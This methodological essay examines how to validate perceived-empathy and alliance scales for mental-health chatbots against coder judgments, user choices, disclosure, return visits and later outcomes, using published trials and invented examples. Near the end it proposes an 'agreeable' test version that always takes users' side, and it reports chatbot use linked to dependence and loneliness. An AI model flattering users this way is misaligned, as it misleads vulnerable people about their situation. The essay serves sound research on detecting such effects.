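A company can reasonably use a language model as a coder, but it should check the model's agreement with experts on each question. The model's kappa with the experts was only 0.17 on whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions, while pairs of experts reached 0.35 to 0.51. A support chatbot's developer would particularly want to catch that behavior. People wrote the supportive replies in all of these conversations, so the model might agree with experts more or less closely on a chatbot's replies.

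Some papers instead report an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure. This score can greatly overstate agreement. For one seven-point question, the F1 score between an expert and the crowd ranged from 45 to 95 out of 100, depending on where the researchers split the scale into "yes" and "no".

### Whether user ratings follow the coding

In one of the four sets of conversations that Kumar and colleagues studied, the recipients also rated the replies they received. On the six questions that allowed a comparison, their ratings agreed more with the crowdworkers' (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Crowdworkers may understand ordinary recipients better than experts do, or, as Kumar and colleagues point out, recipients and crowdworkers may both have given inflated ratings. Kappa is higher when raters are equally generous, so correlation would be a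 better test here because differences in generosity don't affect it.

*The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) did report correlations. The study analyzed 155 text conversations about news articles, 96 of them with chatbots based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and the rest between two people. Users rated from 1 to 7 whether their partner had "genuine empathy". GPT-4o then rated both sides of each conversation without labels showing which were chatbots. Three models trained on EPITOME codes scored the same conversations.

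| Measure | Average for human partners | Average for chatbots | Correlation with user ratings of humans | Correlation with user ratings of chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User rating | 5.42 | 4.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o rating | 4.98 | 4.10 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Emotional reactions (0–2) | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Interpretations (0–2) | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.19 |
| Explorations (0–2) | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.16 | −0.17 |

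Liu and colleagues say that GPT-4o's ratings "aligned" with the users', and on average both did rate humans as more empathic than chatbots. But across the 96 chatbot conversations, the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the users' was only 0.06 (95% confidence interval about −0.14 to 0.26), so a strong relationship is unlikely.

The averages could match even if neither rating had much to do with what the chatbots wrote. The label "Bot:" appeared before each of the chatbot's lines, and someone who thinks no program can have genuine empathy would give a low rating whatever the chatbot wrote. GPT-4o didn't see the users' ratings, but it could identify who was a chatbot 61% of the time, and that may have influenced its own ratings. The EPITOME models are also an imperfect standard, because they were trained on mental health posts from Reddit but scored small talk about the news.

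A weak correlation between ratings and codes can have several causes. One is noise in the measurements. If the codes have a reliability of 0.6 and the ratings 0.8, their correlation can't be expected to exceed √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.69, even if both measure the same thing. Another is a lack of variation, as in the Amanda trial, where every conversation got the top mark for empathy. Users may also have wanted something that the coders didn't count. For example, someone who needed a phone number may feel better understood by a chatbot that provides it than by one that explores their feelings.

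The rating may also depend on whether the user wanted to talk to an AI in the first place. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Among those assigned to the AI, people who had preferred an AI rated its empathy higher than people who had preferred a human. But when a language model coded the AI's replies for empathy, there was no difference between the two groups. Unless the coding missed a difference, people who had wanted an AI felt more empathy from replies that were no more empathic. Their ratings are therefore poor evidence of how the chatbot behaved, even if they accurately report how people felt.

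### Choosing the chatbot over a person

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht tested whether people choose the source whose empathy they rate higher. Participants saw two decks of cards, labeled "HUMAN" and "AI". They imagined a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a deck, read a reply that really came from that source and rated it. Each participant did this for 16 or 20 situations.

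| Source of the human replies | Participants | Choices of a human | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student research assistants | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Student research assistants | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| Crisis responders and writers selected for their empathy | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 |

Imagined grief may not create much need for comfort, so in a fourth study, 148 people chose who should reply to six experiences of their own.

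The gap between ratings and choices doesn't prove the ratings wrong. People may want a human for reasons that a rating of the words can't capture, such as the time a person gives up to listen, which Perry points out. A scale could also have some validity if the people who rate AI highest choose it most often, even when most people prefer humans. The first study provides a little evidence for this. Participants who saw more effort in the human replies than in the AI's chose humans more often, and the published statistics imply a correlation of about 0.35.

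However, these choices would be a poor criterion for testing individual users' scores. In the second study, lasting differences between people accounted for only about 1% of the variation in choices. By a rough calculation, 20 choices would measure someone's preference with a reliability of 0.17, and even a perfect scale could correlate with those choices at only about 0.4. Most participants used both decks, perhaps partly out of curiosity.

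The result also depends on what people are choosing between. In the three experiments by Shi and colleagues, 63% to 76% of people chose the AI over a human. They were choosing a partner for a live conversation rather than a single written reply, which may have made them worry more about a stranger's judgment. People who chose the AI expected slightly more emotional support from a human, but they also expected the human to be much more judgmental, so their choice is not evidence that the AI was more empathetic.

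Letting people choose between an AI and a human can distort ratings too. The AI outscored human strangers on empathy only among people who had chosen it, so a study that gives everyone their preferred source will overstate how empathetic the AI seems to a random user. A conversation can also change which source people prefer. After one conversation, 70% of people assigned to the AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 46% of those assigned to a human.

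A company that wants to use choice as a criterion should offer the alternatives its users really have, such as a friend or a helpline, and ask users why they chose as they did. The choice is more informative if an option has a drawback, such as the long wait for a human reply that participants accepted in the research by Rubin and colleagues.

### Disclosing more

People tend to confide in someone who seems to understand them, so disclosure is an obvious behavior to check perceived empathy scores against. In *A Robot That Listens* (Tran, Cha and Jeong, 2025), a robot asked 60 people nine increasingly personal questions. One version only asked the questions, another added interjections such as "oh no...", and a third also reflected back what people had said.

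| Measure | Questions only | With interjections | With interjections and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' utterances (median) | 249 | 499.5 | 625.5 |
| Seemed to pay attention (average, four-point scale) | 2.45 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| PETS (median, 0–100) | 45.6 | 45.8 | 52.75 |

The differences in talking and perceived attention were statistically significant, but the difference in PETS scores was not. PETS may have missed a real improvement in perceived empathy, or the robot may have encouraged people to talk without seeming more empathic. The study was too small to tell which, because with 20 people per version it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

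People can also talk more without disclosing more. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 3 for the information, thoughts and feelings it revealed, after a check against two human coders (kappas of 0.66 to 0.75). The three groups' scores did not differ significantly in the main test, although a test for a steady increase across the groups just reached significance for information and feelings. The utterance count may exaggerate how much people said, if the robot's interjections broke long answers into pieces. Message counts have a similar problem, since some of Clare's most active users may have been correcting misunderstandings.

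People can also disclose a lot without thinking that the chatbot cares. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* is based on interviews with 21 people in the United States who had perceived empathy from a chatbot. Most considered caring and sharing feelings essential to human empathy but absent from AI. They still told chatbots highly sensitive things, because the chatbots seemed to understand their circumstances and gave useful help. A scale about understanding might therefore predict disclosure better than one with many items about caring. However, the interviews relied on people's recollections, which nobody checked against chat logs.

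More disclosure isn't always good for the user, since a company may store what people tell its chatbot. Researchers who use disclosure as a criterion should count only personal information that the chatbot did not ask for, because otherwise a chatbot will seem empathic just for asking personal questions.

### Coming back

Return visits are the easiest behavior to test scores against because companies already record them. In the Belgian survey *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, alliance scores correlated with how often people used chatbots, at 0.26 in the general public and 0.36 among students. Scores also correlated with the usual length of a conversation among the 73 students (0.33), but not in the general public (0.03). Respondents estimated their own use in four broad categories, and those who used several chatbots didn't say which one they were rating.

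It makes sense that length is the weaker criterion, since a short conversation may have solved the user's problem while a long one made no progress. Convenience may also explain frequent use. Among respondents from the general public, 70% said they used chatbots because the chatbots were always available, and 52% because they felt well supported.

Frequent visits can also be a sign of dependence. Suppose two people open the same app every evening. One is preparing for a difficult talk with her brother and will stop once they have made up. The other has stopped calling his friends because the chatbot is easier. For a month their logs look identical, and both might rate the chatbot highly for empathy. Wanting to return also doesn't prove that someone enjoys using the app, as the experiment by Kirk and colleagues showed.

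In a 28-day experiment that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Before and after the experiment, they said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human. They could say yes to both.

| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
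| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People whose chatbot expressed empathy more often were more likely to choose an AI at the end and less likely to choose a human. This part of the evidence is only correlational, and people with more problems to discuss would have received more sympathy. But if empathic replies do have this effect, a higher perceived-empathy score could go along with more visits and less contact with other people. To tell benefit from dependence, a company needs to find out why users return, whether they are seeing less of their friends, and whether their visits taper off once the original problem is over.

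### Following advice and seeking human help

Whether people follow a chatbot's advice measures its influence more directly than a trust rating, which can fall after a warning without a clear drop in influence. But someone who follows advice may have planned to do the same thing anyway, especially if the chatbot only praised their plan. The advice may also be bad. Before the conversation, researchers can ask people what they plan to do. They can also have independent judges assess the advice, and count how many people made a sensible change to their plans and followed through.

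Seeking human help is hard to interpret because a good conversation could make it more or less likely. A user who feels understood might be encouraged to see a therapist, or might feel well enough not to need one. Many users also have a therapist already. In the Belgian survey, 42% of respondents from the general public were in treatment, and 64% of those had not told their therapist about the chatbot. Shi and colleagues asked only about preferences, which may not match whom people turn to in a crisis.

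This criterion works best when the right action is clear in advance. If a user describes symptoms that need a doctor, coders can check whether the chatbot advised seeing one, and researchers can ask a week later whether the user made an appointment. A scale that gives its highest scores to chatbots whose users don't seek care in such cases should not be used to decide whether to release a chatbot.

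### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

No single criterion is sufficient, so it helps to use several and check whether the results agree. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two attributes by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. They reasoned that every score reflects both the attribute and the method, so two ratings by the same person may correlate just because that person rates generously.

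In the invented example below, 300 people each have one conversation with a chatbot, and researchers measure its empathy and human-likeness in three ways. Users rate the chatbot on both traits. Coders score its replies for empathy, based on interpretations and explorations, and for human-likeness, based on touches such as small talk. For behavior, the researchers record how rarely users have to correct a misunderstanding and how often they treat the chatbot as a person, for example by asking about its day.

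| | Rated empathy | Rated human-likeness | Coded empathy | Coded human-likeness | Empathy behavior | Human-likeness behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated empathy | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Rated human-likeness | 0.50 | (0.88) | | | | |
| Coded empathy | **0.40** | 0.15 | (0.75) | | | |
| Coded human-likeness | 0.18 | **0.45** | 0.25 | (0.80) | | |
| Empathy behavior | **0.35** | 0.12 | **0.38** | 0.11 | (0.70) | |
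| Human-likeness behavior | 0.14 | **0.40** | 0.10 | **0.42** | 0.20 | (0.70) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities. Those in bold are correlations between two methods of measuring the same attribute, and they need to be clearly above zero. Users who gave high empathy ratings tended to get replies that coders found empathic (a correlation of 0.40) and to have fewer misunderstandings to correct (a correlation of 0.35).

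Next, each bold number should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither attribute nor method. Rated empathy correlates at 0.40 with coded empathy but only 0.18 with coded human-likeness, and the correlation between coded empathy and rated human-likeness is only 0.15. The same holds for behavior, where 0.35 is well above 0.14 and 0.12. This pattern supports the scale because it shows that the ratings follow empathy in particular and not just anything that makes a chatbot seem human.

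Campbell and Fiske also wanted the bold numbers to exceed the correlations between different attributes measured by the same method. The scale fails this test because users' ratings of the two attributes correlate at 0.50, which is higher than the correlation between rated empathy and either of the other measures of empathy. The coders' scores for the two attributes correlate at only 0.25, so much of the 0.50 probably comes from users' overall impressions. The company can still use the scale, but it shouldn't treat a correlation between two user ratings as evidence that empathy causes anything.

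Their last requirement is that the attributes relate to each other in the same way whichever method is used to measure them. With only two attributes there is hardly any pattern to compare, so a real study should add a third, such as general liking.

The result would be much worse if rated empathy correlated at 0.15 with coded empathy and 0.40 with coded human-likeness. Users would be giving high empathy ratings to chatbots that made small talk, whether or not they had shown any understanding. Campbell and Fiske found a comparable failure in a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Anyone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

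Random error lowers all of these correlations. Correcting for it raises the 0.40 in the example to about 0.49 and the 0.50 to about 0.56, so random error doesn't explain why the scale failed the third test. Marsh and colleagues have extended the method to use latent correlations, which include this correction.

The methods must also be as independent as possible. If coders see a user write "thank you, that's exactly it", they may score the chatbot's previous reply as more empathic, and the coding will partly repeat the user's opinion. Coders should read what the user wrote before each reply, because they need it to judge whether the chatbot understood the user, but they should score the reply before seeing the user's response.

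## Testing scores against later outcomes

An alliance score can match what coders see in the transcripts and still fail to predict whether the user will feel better two months later. People care about the score mainly for that prediction. In psychotherapy, clients who report a stronger alliance tend to improve more, so it is easy to read a chatbot's high score as a sign that its users will improve too.

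### The benchmark from human therapy

A 2018 meta-analysis by Flückiger and colleagues found that therapeutic alliance correlates with outcome at about 0.28 in face-to-face therapy. If both are normally distributed, about 59 of every 100 clients with an above-average alliance also have an above-average outcome, compared with 50 if alliance and outcome were unrelated. *The association between quality of therapeutic alliance and treatment outcomes in teletherapy* (2024) pooled 34 samples totaling 4,862 people who had therapy by phone or video. The correlation was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.24), equivalent to about 55 in 100 on the same assumption.

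The correlation was only about half as large for teletherapy clients, even though they still had human therapists. It could easily change again when the therapist is a program. Users may improve for reasons that have little to do with the relationship. *AI-Guided Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression and Anxiety* suggests that repetition, structure and easy access might account for most of the benefit. If so, someone could get better by doing a chatbot's exercises even if they find the chatbot cold.

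Part of the correlation between alliance and outcome in human therapy may also come from differences between therapists. If some therapists are both easier to get along with and better at their job, their clients will have stronger alliances and better outcomes. A study of one chatbot lacks this source of correlation because every user talks to the same chatbot.

### CanRelax

CanRelax is an app for people with cancer. Its rule-based chatbot, Lumy, coaches users weekly and encourages them to practice relaxation and mindfulness. In *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026) analyzed 117 users who had completed the WAI-I in week 4 and a questionnaire on anxiety and depression in week 10. Another 160 people lacked the follow-up data. The correlations below are adjusted for users' initial distress, age,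 sex and expectations of the app. A negative correlation means users with a stronger alliance were less distressed later.

| Part | Mean (1–5) | Standard deviation | Correlation with later distress | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 4.04 | 0.95 | −0.10 | −0.27 to 0.09 |
| Goal | 3.46 | 0.74 | −0.19 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Task | 2.79 | 0.75 | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.01 |
| Total | 3.43 | 0.71 | −0.18 | −0.35 to 0.00 |

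The bond had the highest ratings but the weakest link to distress. This doesn't show that tasks and goals matter more than the bond, because a significant correlation and a nonsignificant one may not reliably differ from each other. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the task and bond correlations differ by 0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.26.

A ceiling on the bond scores probably explains little of the gap, though Schläpfer and colleagues suggest it may have hidden a stronger link. At least a quarter of users gave Lumy the top mark on every bond item, so the scale couldn't distinguish between them. But if the underlying bond follows a bell curve, giving everyone in the top quarter the same score shrinks a correlation by only about 5%, and doing so for the top third shrinks it by 8%. Bond scores also varied more than the others, despite the ceiling.

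Two other explanations seem more plausible. First, the bond items named Lumy, while the task and goal items named the app, which supplied the exercises. If the exercises reduced distress, ratings of the app should predict distress better than ratings of the coach do. Second, agreeing with a task item comes close to saying that the treatment is working. Someone who already felt calmer in week 4 would have reason to agree that the exercises were helping, and would probably still be calmer in week 10. Nobody measured distress in week 4, so the analysis can't separate users who improved after the rating from those who had improved before it.

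Even taken at face value, the link is small. Schläpfer and colleagues attribute about 5% of the change in distress to differences in alliance, but squaring −0.18 gives only about 3%.

### Ratings that come after the improvement

Whether a study finds a link between scores and outcomes can depend on when people give the ratings. Haaf, Schefft and colleagues (2024), in *Working alliance and its link to guidance in an internet-based intervention*, studied 301 people with depression who took a 12-week online course. Half also had weekly phone calls with a trainee psychotherapist. The researchers gave both groups the WAI-SR halfway through and at the end. About 18% had dropped out by the end, and the researchers estimated missing scores statistically. The table shows how the WAI-SR scores correlated with total improvement in depression over the 12 weeks, adjusted for how depressed people were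 at the start.

| Group | Alliance in week 6 | Alliance in week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| With phone calls | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Without phone calls | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.15 (not significant) |

In the group with calls, questionnaire scores collected at the end had a correlation with outcomes close to the human benchmark. Scores from week 6, when the questionnaire could still have predicted something, showed no correlation. The teletherapy meta-analysis also found larger correlations when researchers measured alliance late.

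Late ratings may correlate better with outcomes because people who have recovered think well of the treatment. Late ratings may also be better informed, since six weeks might be too soon to judge an online course. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to measure symptoms and alliance at the same time, then see whether alliance predicts further change in symptoms.

The course wasn't a chatbot. People who got no phone calls had no therapist, only a chat function for technical questions, but they still had to rate items such as "My therapist and I respect each other". Their average bond score at the end was 3.30 out of 5.

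*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger results for Ash, a chatbot based on a language model. Among 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety, alliance in week 2 explained 9% of the variance in depression outcomes and 11% of the variance in anxiety outcomes in week 6. These correspond to correlations of about 0.30 and 0.33, slightly above the human benchmark.

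Users who rated the alliance higher early on were also more likely to follow an improving course. But the researchers defined those courses from the start of treatment, so part of the improvement may have come before that rating. Three of the five authors are current or former employees of Ash's developer, a fourth holds shares as an adviser, and the fifth received a research grant from the company. The result may still be right, but someone without a stake in Ash should repeat the analysis and count only the change after week 2.

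Perceived empathy has even less evidence of this kind than alliance. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports a small pilot in which people improved more if their first impression was that the chatbot understood them. People who found it professional or well personalized also improved more. All three ratings could reflect one favorable impression, or the optimism some people bring to any treatment. How much people used the chatbot did not predict improvement, perhaps because the study paid them to use it and some did only enough to get paid.

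### Mediation in a trial of 995 students

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* reports a 2026 trial in which Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety had fallen 2.17 points more with Kai than with group therapy on a 21-point scale. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, according to *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026).

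Students in the Kai group rated Kai on 15 items about warmth, empathy and professionalism (ReachMD, *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial*, 2026). The items came from the Counselor Rating Scale. The trial reported the result as therapeutic alliance, but these qualities are closer to perceived empathy than to alliance in Bordin's sense.

The researchers then fitted a mediation model, in which alliance leads to engagement and engagement leads to improvement. The strength of the whole path is the product of its two steps:

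0.31 (alliance to engagement) × −0.58 (engagement to symptoms) = −0.18

The trial's abstract reports −0.58 for the link between alliance and improvement, which would make that link about twice as strong as in human therapy. ReachMD reports −0.58 for engagement and −0.18 as the indirect effect of alliance. The multiplication fits ReachMD's account, so −0.58 is a poor figure to cite as the correlation between alliance and improvement.

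Random assignment made the Kai group comparable to the other two, so the trial is good evidence that access to Kai reduced anxiety. But the mediation model doesn't prove causation, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how strong an alliance students felt or how many messages they wrote. Motivated students might have rated Kai more highly, written to it more and worked harder on their problems. If motivation correlated at 0.56 with both alliance and engagement, it could produce the whole 0.31 association between them.

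Loneliness is another candidate. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that appears to cover the same trial, reports that the loneliest students spent about twice as long with Kai each week as the least lonely. Lonely students may also find a chatbot warmer. The order of events could also differ from the model's, because students who notice that Kai is helping have a reason both to keep writing and to like it more. If researchers collected the alliance rating at the end of treatment, it can't have caused the messages students sent before then.

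A better test would give some students a warm version of Kai and others a plain version with the same exercises. If the warm version increased alliance, messages and improvement, warmth would be a cause of all three. Researchers would still have to show that warmth helped students improve by increasing alliance, since a warm chatbot might also get students to disclose more and so give them better advice.

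### Therabot's two averages

A randomized trial published in March 2025 compared 106 people who used Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot, with 104 people in a control group. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in users with depression and 31% in those with generalized anxiety. Users also reported a therapeutic alliance similar to the one people report with human therapists.

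A high average alliance rating and a good average improvement can't show that the alliance helped people improve. In this invented example, four users rate their alliance, and their scores on a depression scale fall.

| User | Alliance | Improvement, first case | Improvement, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 3.4 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 3.8 | 8 | 6 |
| D | 4.2 | 10 | 4 |
| **Mean** | **3.6** | **7** | **7** |

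Users with a stronger alliance improved more in the first case and less in the second, perhaps because those in the second enjoyed chatting and skipped the exercises. A paper that reported only the means would not distinguish the two cases. Schläpfer and colleagues point out that the Therabot researchers had alliance data but didn't explore the link between alliance and improvement. The Therabot researchers could still do so with their existing data.

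### Change within a person

Repeated measurements help to show whether alliance or improvement comes first. A cross-lagged panel model uses each person's alliance and symptoms at one time to predict both at the next:

later symptoms = *a* × earlier symptoms + *b* × earlier alliance + error

later alliance = *c* × earlier alliance + *d* × earlier symptoms + error

Among people who started a period with the same symptoms, a negative *b* means that those with the stronger alliance had fewer symptoms at the end. The reverse path, *d*, shows whether symptoms predict later alliance.

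Hlynsson and colleagues fitted this model in their Swedish trial of AI and human feedback for social anxiety. They averaged the weekly scores into three phases and used the 86 patients with complete data. They estimated *b* at −0.11 (p = 0.037). If two patients have equal anxiety but one scores 5 points higher on alliance, the model predicts that this patient's anxiety will be about half a point lower in the next phase, on a scale from 0 to 68. By comparison, patients who took the course ended up 13.6 points lower than those on the waiting list.

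Hlynsson and colleagues conclude in their abstract that alliance predicted symptom reduction "but not the reverse". The second half of that claim is too strong. The standardized path from alliance to symptoms was −0.07 and the path from symptoms to alliance was 0.04, but the study had too few patients to show that the two differ in size. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and say that the result would not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

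This model also mixes differences between people with changes within a person. The two invented patients below begin with equally severe anxiety, but the first does every exercise and the second skips most of them.

| Patient | Alliance in the three phases | Anxiety in the three phases |
|---|---|---|
| Does every exercise | 26, 26, 26 | 38, 30, 22 |
| Skips most exercises | 18, 18, 18 | 38, 36, 34 |

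Alliance predicts later anxiety here, and a cross-lagged model fitted to many patients like these would give a negative *b*. But neither patient's alliance changed, so a change in alliance can't have caused the improvement. The first patient may be more conscientious, which would affect both the ratings and the homework.

A random-intercept version of the model removes stable differences of this kind. It separates each score into the person's own average and the deviation from it, then uses the deviations for prediction. This tests whether a patient's symptoms drop after a phase in which alliance was unusually high for that patient. The two patients above would contribute nothing to this test because their alliance never deviated from its average.

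Hlynsson and colleagues tried to fit this version, but their sample and three phases didn't contain enough information to estimate it. Their estimate of −0.11 therefore describes differences between patients. It also combines patients who got feedback from therapists with those who got it from an AI, so it can't show that alliance with an AI predicts anything. Patients who worked without any feedback improved about as much, which makes it less likely that alliance produced the results.

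The evidence is better for human therapists. Hlynsson and colleagues cite studies in which an improvement in a patient's alliance with the therapist predicted fewer symptoms by the next session. No study described here has shown the same for a chatbot. *Anna vs. Judith* compared two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety and collected weekly ratings of alliance and symptoms for four weeks, which could be used to test this link. Average alliance rose slightly in both groups, but the averages can't show whether the users whose alliance rose then had fewer symptoms.

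A within-person link would also leave the cause uncertain. It rules out stable traits such as conscientiousness, but a user whose exams have just ended may, for that reason alone, feel friendlier toward the chatbot that week and less anxious the next.

### Outcomes that could reveal harm

A study that measures only symptoms might miss the harm that critics of AI companions worry about most. The 28-day ChatGPT experiment by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. It randomly assigned 981 people to text or one of two voices, and to a type of topic. Those assigned personal topics became more willing to confide in an AI.

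People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with open-ended topics, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Measuring only one of these outcomes would have given an incomplete picture. Across all the groups, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent, and socialized less. This last result is a correlation, since people chose how much to use it beyond the required minimum, and lonely people may have used it more.

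In the Kai trial, by contrast, heavier use was associated with a larger drop in anxiety. A scale that predicts use therefore has not yet been shown to predict benefit or harm. People who trusted ChatGPT more tended to become more dependent on it. PETS contains a trust item, so its total score could rise with dependence even if its other items are unrelated to dependence.

Some outcomes are hard to classify as good or bad. Dolan reports that students who used Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek therapy, which is good if they had recovered but bad if they still needed help. In the companion paper, 53 of the 99 students in the Kai group who began above the usual cutoff for depression were still above it after 12 weeks. Researchers should report both intentions to seek therapy and ratings of the chatbot for people who remain above the cutoff. If the highest ratings came from people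 who were still depressed and no longer intended to seek therapy, high scores on the scale would be associated with a bad outcome.

People can feel worse for a while without being harmed. At the end of the Swedish trial, 47% of those who answered said they had experienced more anxiety, which is common when treatment involves facing feared situations. Researchers need a later follow-up to see whether the anxiety passed. They also need to contact people who dropped out. In the Ash study, only 5 of 217 users had clearly worsened on depression by week 6, but the analysis included only people who had completed at least one follow-up.

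### A complete validation study

Suppose the company with the support chatbot for lonely adults wants to know whether it can use its perceived-empathy scale to decide which version to release. It already knows that users understand the items. It still needs to find out whether scores rise when the chatbot understands users better, whether higher scores predict less loneliness, and whether choosing the higher-scoring version would be good for users.

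The researchers prepare three versions of the chatbot. All three have the same name, AI label and exercises, and use equally friendly language.

- The **accurate** version works out what users mean and disagrees with them when it should.
- The **inaccurate** version regularly gets their point slightly wrong.
- The **agreeable** version understands users no better than the inaccurate one but always takes their side.

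Before the study, coders who don't know which version wrote which reply check that the versions differ as planned. Because some participants will use a worse chatbot for weeks, the researchers exclude anyone in crisis, keep the safety responses identical, tell participants that the versions differ in quality, and offer everyone the best version afterward.

About 250 people per version must finish the study for it to have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. If a third drop out, the company has to recruit 1,125 people in total. The researchers follow everyone they assigned to a version, including people who stop using the chatbot.

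| Time | Measurements |
|---|---|
| Before the first conversation | Loneliness, symptoms, expectations, and contact with friends and family |
| End of week 1, after at least three conversations | Perceived empathy and loneliness |
| Weeks 2 to 6 | The same two measures every week |
| Week 8 | An interviewer's rating of loneliness, a friend's report of contact, dependence on the chatbot, and use of other help |
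| Month 6 | The week 8 measures again |

Someone other than the user has to provide the main outcomes, because a person who gives generous ratings may also report less loneliness. The teletherapy meta-analysis found larger correlations when the outcome came from the patient's perspective, as such a bias would produce. An interviewer can assess loneliness, but still depends on what the user says about it. A friend can report how often they met, but someone can meet friends every week and still feel lonely. The study therefore needs both the interviewer's assessment and the friend's report, and neither person should know which version the user had or the user's scores.

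The researchers publish their predictions before recruiting anyone, including the results that would count against the scale.

| Prediction | Result that would count against the scale |
|---|---|
| In week 1, the accurate version scores higher than the inaccurate one. | The confidence interval rules out a difference as large as 0.3 standard deviations. |
| Among users of the same version, higher week 1 scores predict less loneliness in week 8, after adjustment for loneliness before the study and in week 1. | The confidence interval rules out a correlation as strong as 0.10. |
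| After a week in which a user's score is above their own average, their loneliness falls below its usual course. | The estimate is close to zero and precise enough to rule out a useful effect. |
| Versions with higher scores reduce loneliness more. | The agreeable version scores at least as high as the accurate one but helps less. |
| Users who give higher scores don't lose touch with their friends. | Friends of high scorers report a larger drop in contact. |

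With 750 people, the second test is precise enough to show that a correlation is weak. An observed correlation of 0.02 would have a confidence interval with an upper limit of only 0.09, so the researchers couldn't blame the result on the sample size.

The fourth prediction matters most when choosing a release, and a scale that passes the second can still fail it. In these invented results, the interviewer rates loneliness from 0 to 100.

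| Version | Perceived empathy in week 1 (0–100) | Average fall in loneliness by week 8 | Correlation between score and fall, within the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 70 | 9 | 0.20 |
| Inaccurate | 58 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Agreeable | 74 | 4 | 0.20 |

Within every version, users who felt better understood became less lonely, so the company could use low scores to spot users who might need more help. But if it released the version with the highest average score, it would release the agreeable one, which helped no more than the version that kept missing the point. Even in a large sample, a correlation among users of one chatbot can't show whether a chatbot with a higher average score helps more.

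If the scale instead ranked the accurate version first, the company would have good evidence for using the scale to compare similar versions. It still wouldn't know whether feeling understood made people less lonely, because the accurate version might also have identified what was keeping them at home and so suggested better ways to meet people. The researchers could test this by giving everyone the same suggestions, written in advance by a person, and varying only how well the chatbot responds to what users say about their feelings.
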